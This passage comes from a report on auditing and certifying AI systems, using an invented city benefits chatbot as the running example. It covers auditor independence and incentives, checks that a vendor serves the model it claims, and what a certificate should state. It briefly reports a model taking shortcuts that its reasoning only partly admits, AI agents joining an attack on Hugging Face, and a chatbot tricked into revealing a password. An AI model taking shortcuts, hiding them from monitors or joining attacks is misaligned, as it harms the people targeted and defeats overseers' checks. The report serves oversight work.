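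At the end of that run, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts. Reading the reasoning is therefore an easy way to find problems, and an auditor should follow up any admission. If the reasoning contains no admission, that is weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

### Interviewing the people behind a system

Records can't show why a department bought a chatbot or whether anyone asked caseworkers what they needed. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding out. The Carnegie Mellon University team calls it assurance because it covers how people built a system as well as what the system does, and because it is meant to improve the system.

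The assessor starts with a responsibility matrix, which shows how much responsibility each of six groups has at each stage of a system's life. The groups are leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and the communities the system affects. The stages run from deciding whether AI is worth using at all to monitoring the system after launch. The assessor uses the matrix to work out whom to question about what, takes the questions from an interview protocol, and also collects data, code, models and documents.

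The assessor then grades the system using a maturity matrix with four levels: lagging, basic, intermediate and industry-leading. The assessor grades process and outcome separately. For example, one pair of rows covers whether a system suits the organisation's existing work. The process grade is lagging if the team never considered how staff do the task today, and the outcome grade is lagging if the old way of working is better on every relevant count. The final report gives the whole system one of four ratings, the lowest of which means the assessor had inadequate access to perform the evaluation.

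Kim and colleagues tried the method on two real systems. A large private firm had used the first to tag business documents but had already shut it down. The second, still in testing, was meant to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. The researchers interviewed four people about the document tagger and seven about the housing tool, then asked six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance to comment on the method.

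The interviews uncovered problems that no test of the software would have shown. The document tagger existed partly because leaders wanted to show they were doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that the tagger was feasible. The team hadn't adequately consulted the staff who were supposed to use it, and one designer described "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, a staff member who used the tool wanted to know how it affected people seeking housing but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on the housing tool, and staff turnover had left gaps in what people could remember, which is a good reason to interview people early.

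The experts mostly found the method clear and comprehensive, but one thought it too high-level and another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI. A third expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with volunteering for third-party assurance.

This is early evidence that the interviews find real problems, but it doesn't show that the full method works. The researchers ran both pilots themselves and revised the materials as they went. They collected no data, performance results or documents in either pilot, so the half of the method concerned with outcomes remains largely untried. They didn't interview anyone seeking housing, and the staff member who used the housing tool doubted that people seeking housing would understand the questions. The accounting firm PwC, which could sell this kind of service, sponsors the centre that helped fund the research.

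A city could still use the responsibility matrix for the hypothetical chatbot almost as it is, adding a column for the developer of the underlying model. The grading would need more work because the maturity matrix gives all its subcategories equal weight, so a good fit with office routines could offset a poor result on accuracy.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Readers of an audit report need to know how thoroughly the auditor investigated and how much the auditor accepted without verification. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to convey this, though their cost estimates are rough.

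| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor gets | What the audit can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Test access to several versions of one system, some internal information, a few interviews | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the workings of key systems, unredacted safety documents, interviews across the company | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud |
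| AAL-3, high | Several years; possibly several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, and authority to examine anything | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring or collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; possibly several million dollars a year | Checks on the hardware itself, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

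The two lower levels differ mainly in the source of the evidence. At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of what the company says. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and compares release records with the official procedure. This can expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but it probably won't catch a company determined to lie.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year. They thought the top two levels might follow in 2027 if investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI, including AIUC, and would benefit if companies took this advice.

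The scheme fits an ordinary deployer poorly. Even the cheapest level could cost as much as New York's entire MyCity chatbot did. The levels are also written for a company with secret models, large training runs and computing power to account for, none of which a benefits department has. The department's most important evidence is its record of conversations with residents, but the levels are defined mainly by access to models, training and internal decisions. An auditor who read every log of the invented chatbot but never saw the model's weights would not clearly match any level.

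A city can copy the practice of stating what an audit could not have detected. For the invented chatbot, the auditor might write: "We asked 1,000 questions over six weeks and read 300 conversations from March. We relied on the vendor's statement that its configuration did not change between our visits." A council member could then ask whether to pay for a check on that statement.

### Confirming that residents get the audited version

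Even with an agreed scope, an auditor may approve a different version of a chatbot from the one residents use. Brundage and colleagues note that a company may send some users, or everyone at certain times of day, to a different model. This is often routine engineering, but some sellers substitute cheaper models without telling the customer.

Shadow APIs resell indirect access to well-known AI models, and *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines whether they supply the models they advertise. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) cites an audit in which 45.83% of the services tested failed a fingerprint check, which compares a service's replies to specially chosen questions with those of known models. The audit shows that customers can pay for one model and receive another, but it doesn't estimate how often a city's vendors cheat, because they have contracts and reputations to lose.

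*KBF* (2026) describes a fingerprint based on the limits of a model's knowledge. The auditor uses the developer's official service to find questions that the genuine model answers the same way every time, preferably ones that a cheaper model answers differently, and then puts them to the suspect service. In trials on 16 services, the method caught all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of genuine models. The detection result is strong, but with only 16 genuine cases, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 17%, which is a lot when an alarm amounts to accusing a vendor of fraud.

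Partial substitution is harder to catch. If the vendor in the invented case sent 5% of questions to a cheaper model, an auditor who asked 20 questions would have a 36% chance of never reaching it. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses this problem and also warns against wrongly flagging an honest service that runs the right model with different settings from the auditor's. Its method requires the auditor to run a copy of the model, which is possible only if the developer shares the weights. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) adds that related models often behave alike, and that instructions or edits to the replies can hide the remaining differences. A benefits chatbot has both instructions and filters, so its replies alone may not reveal which model wrote them.

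The process around the model also has to stay the same. *FARE* (2026), which concerns image generators, treats the model and that process together as the certified product. The auditor collects samples at certification and later checks whether new images could have come from the same combination. A city could similarly save the chatbot's answers to a few hundred questions, though a nightly update to the rulebooks would legitimately change some of the answers.

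Secure hardware offers stronger proof. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use a sealed area of a computer that encrypts its memory and can prove to outsiders which software it is running. The process has three main steps:

1. The developer loads an encrypted model into the sealed area, and the auditor loads encrypted test questions. Neither can read the other's material.
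2. The sealed area runs the test and publishes a signed result. The result includes a hash of the model, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the model.
3. When a member of the public later asks a question, another sealed area checks that its model has the same hash before answering, and signs the reply.

This would also keep the test questions out of the vendor's records. The prototype was far too slow for a public service, producing 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor. A 200-token answer would take almost two minutes. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 12 cents. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on suitable graphics processors to cut the overhead to about five times the normal cost. Users would still have to trust the company that makes the hardware.

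The service can also supply a mathematical proof of which model produced an answer. A full proof can take hundreds of seconds per question for models with billions of parameters. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, check only a sample of the computation, which reduces the time to produce a proof from minutes to milliseconds. The resulting proof is somewhat larger and gives a statistical guarantee instead of a complete one.

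A small city can start without any of this. The developer's bills to the vendor, which the vendor doesn't write, probably show which model the vendor used and how much. The auditor could compare them with the chatbot's logs, record hashes of the instructions and software on the day of the test, and return unannounced on a few random days to check that the hashes still match. This wouldn't stop a vendor willing to forge records, but it should catch most unrecorded changes and make a substitution risky.

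### Privacy and trade secrets

The most useful evidence about a benefits chatbot is also the most sensitive. It includes messages that residents did not write for an auditor to read, and instructions and search methods that the vendor may regard as trade secrets.

Brundage and colleagues suggest arrangements that other industries already use. Companies considering a merger often let a small "clean team" examine confidential files in a controlled room and keep its members away from decisions where the information would create a conflict. An AI auditor could work on the company's premises or on a monitored computer, under a confidentiality agreement with penalties for leaks. Software can also let each side keep its material hidden from the other. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such software from the nonprofit OpenMined, but only on small systems that were not in public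 use.

For the invented chatbot, the auditor could choose 300 conversation numbers at random, and department staff could remove names, addresses and case numbers from those conversations. The auditor would then read the text on a department computer and take only the counts out of the building. The staff should leave in residents' circumstances, because a child's disability or a recent job loss may be what makes an answer wrong. Someone who knows a resident might still recognise them from those details, which is a reason to use few readers and a small sample.

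Deleting conversations quickly protects residents from leaks but destroys any evidence that the chatbot misled them. A reasonable compromise would be to delete most conversations after a month and keep a random sample, with names removed, until the auditor has finished. The chatbot should tell residents about this before they type anything.

Trade secrets are easier to handle, since the auditor can read the vendor's instructions without publishing them. The vendor should not be able to keep the conditions, the number of tests or the results confidential, because nobody can judge the verdict without them.

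A vendor can also use confidentiality as an excuse to refuse access. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditing standards allow, and that an independent party settle disputes quickly. The city could write into the contract that any condition the auditor could not check counts as unmet. Under that rule, the one-page summary that New York's technology office gave the Comptroller's auditors would not have counted as evidence of adequate testing.

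### Testing without permission

Every arrangement described so far depends on someone agreeing to an audit. Outsiders often find problems before anyone has commissioned an audit, as the reporters did in New York. But a researcher who sends a chatbot hundreds of probing questions may break its terms of use, and could lose their account or face a legal threat.

A safe harbour is a promise or a law that protects people who test in good faith. Computer security researchers already have some of this protection. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop where speakers from universities, companies and civil society discussed extending such protection to AI testing. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, a cybersecurity group, said that laws written for security testing need to explicitly cover bias, discrimination and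 harmful outputs. Under a narrow law, someone who tricked the benefits chatbot into revealing a password might be protected, while someone who showed that it gave worse answers in Spanish might not be. Deborah Raji, who has worked as an AI auditor, said that one barrier auditors face is the lack of protection against retaliation.

The objection is that a safe harbour could shelter people who do harm. An attacker could claim to be a researcher, and a careless tester could expose residents' data. Brundage and colleagues therefore want to protect only testers who follow established good practice, and to leave no gap in liability for harm. That seems right if the conditions are simple enough for a journalist or a tenants' group to meet. If only accredited firms qualified, the law would protect the people least likely to test without permission.

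The city in the invented case could begin by publishing a policy that allows anyone to question the chatbot using made-up circumstances, within a daily limit. The city would ask testers to report serious errors to the comptroller. Testers would have to stop if they came across a real person's information, and to arrange any test of the caseworker line in advance, since each fake call could keep a resident waiting.

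The vendor and the developer would have to accept the policy too, because either might otherwise block a tester's account. They should also agree on who passes reports along. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Google DeepMind, pointed out at the workshop that a flaw in a model can affect every company that builds on it, and that it isn't clear whom the finder should tell. If a tenants' group found that the chatbot misread appeal deadlines because of a fault in the model, chatbots at benefits offices in other cities might be giving the same wrong dates.

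## Choosing, paying and supervising auditors

Suppose the vendor of the invented benefits chatbot can choose its own auditor and gets two offers. One firm will write new questions, read residents' conversations and take six weeks. The other promises a certificate in ten days at half the price. If the city accepts either certificate, the vendor has little reason to hire the first firm.

Auditors know that they may lose clients they fail, while a reputation for leniency brings in work. They can also save money by testing less, since a client that wants a pass won't complain about a short test. Auditors can be lenient without taking a bribe or even being consciously dishonest. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they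 are deeply involved in a client's interests. It also cites a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies probably had more business at stake.

### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues tested the effect of making auditors independent of the companies they audit. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the state regulator.

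The regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the audit reports were unreliable, even though the rules looked strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, an audit firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

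The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose about half at random and changed four things for them:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these "backchecks" but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
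- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other factories kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges made surprise checks at some of them too, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

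| Result | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just under the legal limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of particle readings exceeded the limit, while the colleges found that 59% did. A figure just under the limit is convenient to invent because it shows compliance without looking suspiciously good.

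Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules. The same firms reported differently when their incentives changed, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

Factories in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, a modest reduction. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading exceeded the limit by less than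 half. Accurate audits led factories to clean up mainly when a bad result was likely to bring a severe penalty.

The researchers tested the changes as a package, so they couldn't measure how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began earning a bonus for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus helped, but this comparison was not randomised. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Without backchecks, for example, an auditor could keep the higher fee and go on inventing readings. Some false reporting continued even with all four changes, and the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors if the scheme had lasted longer than two years. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300.

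### The TRUSTe privacy seal

Gujarat's factories had to undergo an audit, but when certification is voluntary, the certifier also has to worry about who applies. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) studied TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals for companies to display on their websites.

A seal is useful evidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones:

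P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

Edelman checked this on about half a million popular websites, using data from SiteAdvisor, whose software signed up to sites and installed their programs to look for spam and spyware. Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without one, so visitors should have trusted a site slightly less if it had the seal.

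A well-known retailer gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, while a dubious site gains a lot. Dubious sites will therefore apply if the check is easy to pass, a problem economists call adverse selection. The privacy certifier TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves. It charged up to $7,999 a year for certification and earned no fee when it turned a site down. In its first ten years it revoked two certificates. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

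TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both claims could be true without refuting Edelman, because a certifier can improve every site it accepts and still attract sites that are worse than average. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor's tests differed from TRUSTe's rules, which did not limit how much email a site could send. Some of the 50 sites may have complied with them, though few visitors would have known what the rules left out. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

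BBBOnLine's stricter privacy seal did better. Only 3 of the 287 sites in the study that held it (about 1%) were untrustworthy, although with so few sites this could be luck. BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail, built up a backlog, and issued only 631 of these seals before closing the programme to new applicants. A strict certifier may struggle to survive if companies can choose a lenient one, or none.

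In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that TRUSTe had also skipped more than 1,000 annual reviews between 2006 and January 2013, while telling the public that it recertified companies every year. The FTC also alleged that TRUSTe let clients keep describing it as a nonprofit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe replied that the missed reviews were less than 10% of those it had scheduled and involved clients with multiyear contracts, according to PNRC's *FTC Penalizes TRUSTe* (2014).

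TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle, and the FTC (2015) approved a final order that prohibits it from misrepresenting its certification process. Advocacy groups called the payment far too low. The FTC replied that the payment reflected "a significant portion" of what clients had paid for the missing reviews, according to MediaPost's *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC*. The payment was less than $200 per missed review. A certifier that risks losing only part of what it earned from skipped reviews has little financial reason to do them, although each later violation of the order could have cost TRUSTe up to $16,000.

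### Applying this to AI

AI auditors would have much the same incentives as TRUSTe and the auditors in Gujarat. Backchecks would be easier, since repeating a chatbot test doesn't require a trip to a factory. In the invented case, a second team could regrade a random fifth of the auditor's transcripts and ask the chatbot 200 new questions. Regrading would expose an auditor who marked wrong answers as right. The new questions would help expose one who had chosen easy questions, but a small difference from the auditor's result would not be evidence of cheating. If the chatbot's true rate of wrong refusals were 2%, the second team would usually find between one and eight in 200.

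Other parts of the experiment would be harder to copy. Gujarat had legal limits for each pollutant and standard ways to measure them, while two honest AI auditors may disagree about whether an answer is wrong. Gujarat also had dozens of certified audit firms. A city might find only two that can test a benefits chatbot, and both might already work for the vendor. An AI auditor also has to spend time learning how a system works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that where this learning takes a long time, as in financial auditing, assigning an auditor for longer than one year may be better.

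Most current proposals for AI audits don't go as far as Gujarat did. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that under the leading plans for independent verification organizations, developers would typically choose and pay their own assessors. These plans include the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that succeeded the draft Great American AI Act. California bans payment that depends on the result but still lets a company choose its assessor. The plan for general-purpose models in Tech Policy Press comes closer to the Gujarat system, because a fund run by an independent nonprofit would select and pay the assessors.

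A city can do something similar with one contract. The vendor of the invented chatbot could pay the city a fixed audit fee when it signs. The comptroller would then pick a qualified firm at random and appoint it as auditor for three years. The vendor could object to a firm that worked for a competitor, but could not dismiss one for reporting failures. The department shouldn't choose the auditor either, since it also has reasons to want the chatbot to pass.

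### AIUC's many roles

AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for AI agents. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* reports the security researcher Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. It compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings became inflated. AIUC could gain a certification fee, and later an insurance customer, by making its test easy to pass.

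AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict. On The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a podcast whose host has invested in AIUC, Rune Kvist said that the rating agency Moody's had no financial "skin in the game", only its reputation. His co-founder, Rajiv Dattani, said that insurers would pay AIUC according to the profit on the policies, so large losses would reduce its income. Their favourite precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers funded around 1900 because electrical wiring was burning down houses. Kvist also told Fortune (2025) that companies that pass the AIUC-1 audit could get better insurance terms, as drivers do for cars with airbags.

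This is a reasonable answer for failures that lead to insurance claims. If a certified shopping agent issued unapproved refunds, the shop could make a claim and AIUC could lose part of its income. But AIUC has less at stake than a full insurer. *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), published by Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, describes AIUC as designing and pricing policies that a licensed partner issues. The partner pays the claims, and AIUC earns commission, some of which may depend on losses.

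Customers can also buy the certificate without the insurance. Dattani expects almost every valuable use of AI to need outside testing but only some to need insurance. If an uninsured customer's system fails, AIUC has already collected its fee and has no insurance income to lose.

Insurance would do even less for the hypothetical benefits chatbot, because residents who give up after a wrong answer are unlikely to make a claim. LawAI wants to make liability insurance compulsory, which would put insurers' own money behind their risk assessments. This requirement would address the problem of customers who skip the insurance, but not harm that never leads to a claim.

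Insurers may also raise their prices instead of demanding better tests. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed the means to verify customers' security. Insurers therefore learned to price the risk but could do little to reduce it.

AIUC could answer much of the criticism by letting someone else accredit its auditors and by publishing how many systems fail. Until then, a city should treat an AIUC-1 certificate as a reason to shortlist a vendor and have its own auditor test the chatbot.

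### Doubts about SOC 2 reports

The AICPA's partnership with AIUC brings in accountants, who have long had rules on independence. But *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* notes that firms compete for repeat business and that promises of "fast and easy" audits have threatened the credibility of accountants' own SOC reports. Restoring that credibility is largely up to the AICPA, the accountants' professional body, because it governs SOC 2. The AICPA has a strong interest in protecting the reputation of the reports, but its members also earn money by selling them.

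The same could happen to the combined SOC 2 and AIUC-1 offering. If buyers check only whether a vendor has a report, the quickest and cheapest auditor will win the work. A city can reward better auditors by reading each report's description of the tests and their results. The city should be suspicious if an auditor tested very little or if several vendors' reports have nearly identical wording.

### Depending on the company for access and tools

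An auditor can depend on a company that pays it no fee. In summer 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face. METR used about $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free, according to the news report in the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. METR used a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack.

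The gift did not keep METR from publishing embarrassing findings, including that about 700 agents had joined the attack. But a company can decline to provide something so expensive next time, which gives an investigator who expects to need it again a reason to soften criticism. Separately, a model used to investigate a related model may share its blind spots, and so overlook or excuse the behaviour that the investigators are looking for.

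Access creates a similar problem. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, distinguishes between producing facts, for example by testing a model, and analysing existing evidence. The two need different skills, and he doubts that one organisation should do both. Separating them could also help with independence, because a tester needs the company's cooperation, but a second organisation could review the tester's published evidence without it. A reader commented that Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, kept quiet because Enron was too valuable a client to lose. Shlegeris agreed that the tension was worrying, but said that Redwood could manage without official relationships with AI developers.

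Nonprofits also need donors. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy work at OpenAI, founded a nonprofit institute that calls for independent audits of frontier AI. Its funders include AIUC and Fathom, the nonprofit behind California's SB 813, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Both would benefit if audits became more common. This shows how few organisations work in this field and how closely they are connected, though it doesn't make the institute's research wrong. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that "being a purely independent evaluator is nearly impossible" for now.

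Testing the invented chatbot costs so little that the city could avoid most of this by paying for the auditor's questions itself and having another developer's model help with the grading. Independent testers of a frontier model can hardly avoid using the company's systems, so a law or contract could require the company to provide a fixed amount of access every year, regardless of the last report's findings.

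### Competence

An auditor can be completely independent and still miss most errors. Shea Brown, who runs the audit firm BABL AI, told Fathom that clients cannot tell which firms can do the work. He would set up accreditation first.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, covers part of this. It sets requirements for organisations that certify others against ISO/IEC 42001, including what their auditors must know about AI. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, which bars them from consulting on systems they certify. An accreditation body can check a certifier against both standards. This should prevent certifiers from sending auditors who lack knowledge of AI to assess AI companies.

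ISO/IEC 42006 covers audits of management systems, so meeting it is poor evidence that a firm can test a chatbot. An auditor could know ISO/IEC 42001 thoroughly and still be unable to tell whether a benefits chatbot is right that a part-time job disqualifies a mother from food assistance.

Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people who work in AI assurance (a broad term that includes audits), evaluation, standards or training. They did the study, *Going pro?*, for the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. The interviewees agreed that AI auditors need technical knowledge, fluency in the law and experience of managing risk, but disagreed about how much of each an auditor needs and who should accredit or certify auditors. Some welcomed standards because they clarify what an auditor should do, while others felt that in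 practice standards often narrow the work.

Groves and colleagues recommend certifying auditors in modules, so that someone could qualify in general methods and then in a field such as finance. They warn that certification won't solve every problem and want the industry to develop strong professional norms too. The study draws on only 15 interviews, so it is better evidence of what practitioners disagree about than of how common each view is. Some interviewees would also benefit if auditing became a more established profession.

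Modules suit the invented chatbot, because no single person is likely to have every skill the audit needs. The team would include a benefits lawyer to judge the answers, a statistician to choose the sample and a fluent Spanish speaker. Checking the whole team's qualifications would make more sense than relying on a firm's name.

*Going pro?* also defines a third party more strictly than ISO does. It counts any auditor that has a contract with the audited company as a second party. By that definition, many commercial "third-party" AI audits are second-party audits. A firm that the comptroller hired to audit the vendor would still be a third party.

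### Inspecting the auditors

After the collapse of Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a private nonprofit, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, to supervise the auditors of US public companies. The board decides which firms may do these audits, and it can investigate and fine those firms. Fathom cites the board as one reason financial audits became credible. A similar nonprofit could inspect AI auditors.

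Such a body would look closely at finished audits, which accreditation often doesn't do. It could take a random fifth of an auditor's completed work, regrade the transcripts and repeat some of the tests, as Gujarat's engineering colleges did with pollution readings. An auditor who wrongly passed ten systems would have only about an 11% chance of having none of them sampled. The nonprofit could publish each firm's results to help small cities that can't judge auditors themselves.

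An accounting firm needs the US board's permission to audit public companies, whereas an AI auditor that disliked an inspection could leave a nonprofit's voluntary scheme and keep its clients. Inspectors also need agreed rules to inspect against, and AI auditing has few. If the nonprofit relied on fees from the auditors it inspected, it would have the same conflict of interest as auditors paid by the companies they audit.

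Inspection also leaves audited companies free to choose their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues point out that US companies still hired and paid their own auditors even after Sarbanes-Oxley. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, had testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but the Act did not require it.

The proposal is still worth trying on a small scale. Several cities could agree to accept audits only from firms that allow inspections, which would give the nonprofit some power without a new law. They could pay for the scheme with a small charge on each AI contract and begin with audits of one kind of system, such as benefits chatbots, for which they had already agreed on conditions. The inspections would work best if auditors were also assigned at random, because vendors would otherwise still have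 a reason to look for the most lenient firm that could pass an inspection.

### When a standards body should do audits

A standards body that sells audits has a reason to write conditions that attract customers. When a system it approved fails, it may also have to either admit that its conditions were too weak or blame its own auditors. ISO avoids these problems by leaving certification to others.

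When nobody else has written the conditions, auditors may have to help their clients write them. Chowdhury told Fathom that she helps clients define what counts as good "a hundred percent of the time". She would prefer clear standards, because an auditor who helps a client choose the definition and then tests against it is partly checking their own work. This is a good reason for standards bodies to concentrate on writing conditions.

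Underwriters Laboratories has both written safety standards and tested products against them for more than a century, but it began with money from insurers, who had to pay when a house burned down. A standards body for benefits chatbots has no such backer, because residents bear the losses.

The standards body should still carry out audits in two situations. The first is when it pilots new conditions. Before publishing its conditions for benefits chatbots, for example, the body could test a few volunteers' systems at its own expense and have two teams grade the same answers. If the teams often disagreed about whether "you may not qualify" counts as a refusal, the body would know to rewrite that condition. It should publish what it learned but issue no certificates, so that vendors have no reason to press for a pass.

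The second is backchecking other auditors until an inspection body exists. The standards body knows what its conditions mean, and if it sells no audits, it can't gain business by exposing a rival or going easy on a client. Cities or a foundation could pay for this work in advance. Separate firms should do the audits that lead to certificates, even if the first cities have to wait several months for a qualified firm.

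## Issuing, limiting and withdrawing a certificate

After testing the hypothetical benefits chatbot, an auditor has a list of findings, but the city needs a decision on whether residents may use it. Before testing begins, the group that writes the conditions should settle how findings will lead to that decision, because once the vendor and the department know which condition the chatbot failed, both have a reason to argue that the condition was minor.

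Kuch and Kirmes argue in *AI Certification* that the procedures for certifying AI are largely in place, though the tests are still in development. Both work for Germany's accreditation body, which has a stake in the existing procedures, but much of what a city needs does exist.

### From findings to a verdict

NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board for certifiers, reproduces the ISO rules for certifying AI management systems. Two of these rules would work equally well for certifying a chatbot. First, the people who carried out the audit can't decide on the certificate. Second, before granting a certificate, the certifier must confirm that the client has corrected any major failure, but it can accept a plan for correcting a minor one.

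A city could build four verdicts on that distinction.

| Verdict | When it applies | Example for the invented chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Full pass | The chatbot meets every condition | It passes in English and Spanish |
| Conditional pass | The only failures are minor ones that couldn't cost anyone a benefit | The vendor's release records lack a signature |
| Restriction | A serious failure affects one use, language or group, and the vendor can switch that part off | Answers about housing benefits are unreliable |
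| Refusal | A serious failure affects everyone, or the auditor couldn't get the evidence | The chatbot transfers conversations without asking |

A conditional pass is the easiest verdict to abuse, because the vendor gets its certificate immediately and can then let the repair deadline slip. AIUC suggests recording an expiry date for each exception. The city could go further and make the whole certificate lapse on that date unless the certifier has confirmed the repair.

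### Why an average is a poor verdict

Suppose the chatbot scores 99, 98, 97 and 96 out of 100 on four conditions and 60 on consent. Its average is 90, even though it sent 40% of the transferred conversations to a caseworker without the resident's permission. Correct answers about food benefits don't make up for that. The vendor could also raise the average by working on whichever condition is cheapest to improve.

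Averages are useful for comparing vendors that have all met the minimum. Requiring a pass on every condition gives a good chatbot more chances to fail through bad luck. If it had a 95% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it would pass all five only 77% of the time. Larger tests and a single retake of any failed condition would reduce this risk.

### What the certificate must state

ISO's rules require a management-system certificate to identify the holder, the certifier, the standard and its version, the scope, and the dates of issue and expiry. ISO/IEC 42006 adds a notice that the certificate does not authorise the holder to label its products. UL Solutions' *AI Management System Certification Service Terms* (2026) also disclaims any guarantee about particular AI systems.

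The ISO list doesn't include test results, so a certificate for a deployment has to contain more.

| Item | What readers might wrongly assume without it |
|---|---|
| Scope | The certificate covers the vendor's other products |
| Version of the system | The model that arrived last month has passed |
| Edition of the conditions | Two vendors with the same certificate met the same requirements |
| Dates of the tests | A certificate issued in March describes the system in March, although the tests took place in November |
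| Number and source of tests | Ten easy questions and 1,000 hard ones are equally good evidence |
| Failures | A restricted chatbot met every condition |
| Exclusions | Someone checked the caseworkers' advice |
| Expiry and current status | A suspended certificate is still valid |

The edition matters because AI standards change quickly. Mindgard describes AIUC-1 as updated quarterly, so two certificates issued in the same year may be based on different requirements.

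The certificate should be a web page that the certifier controls, linked from the chatbot, because a printed certificate looks the same after a suspension. Under ISO's rules, a certifier has to disclose a certificate's status only if asked. It must also keep information about its client confidential unless it has told the client in advance what it will publish. The city's contract should therefore list every item in the table as public.

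### Why a yearly certificate suits AI poorly

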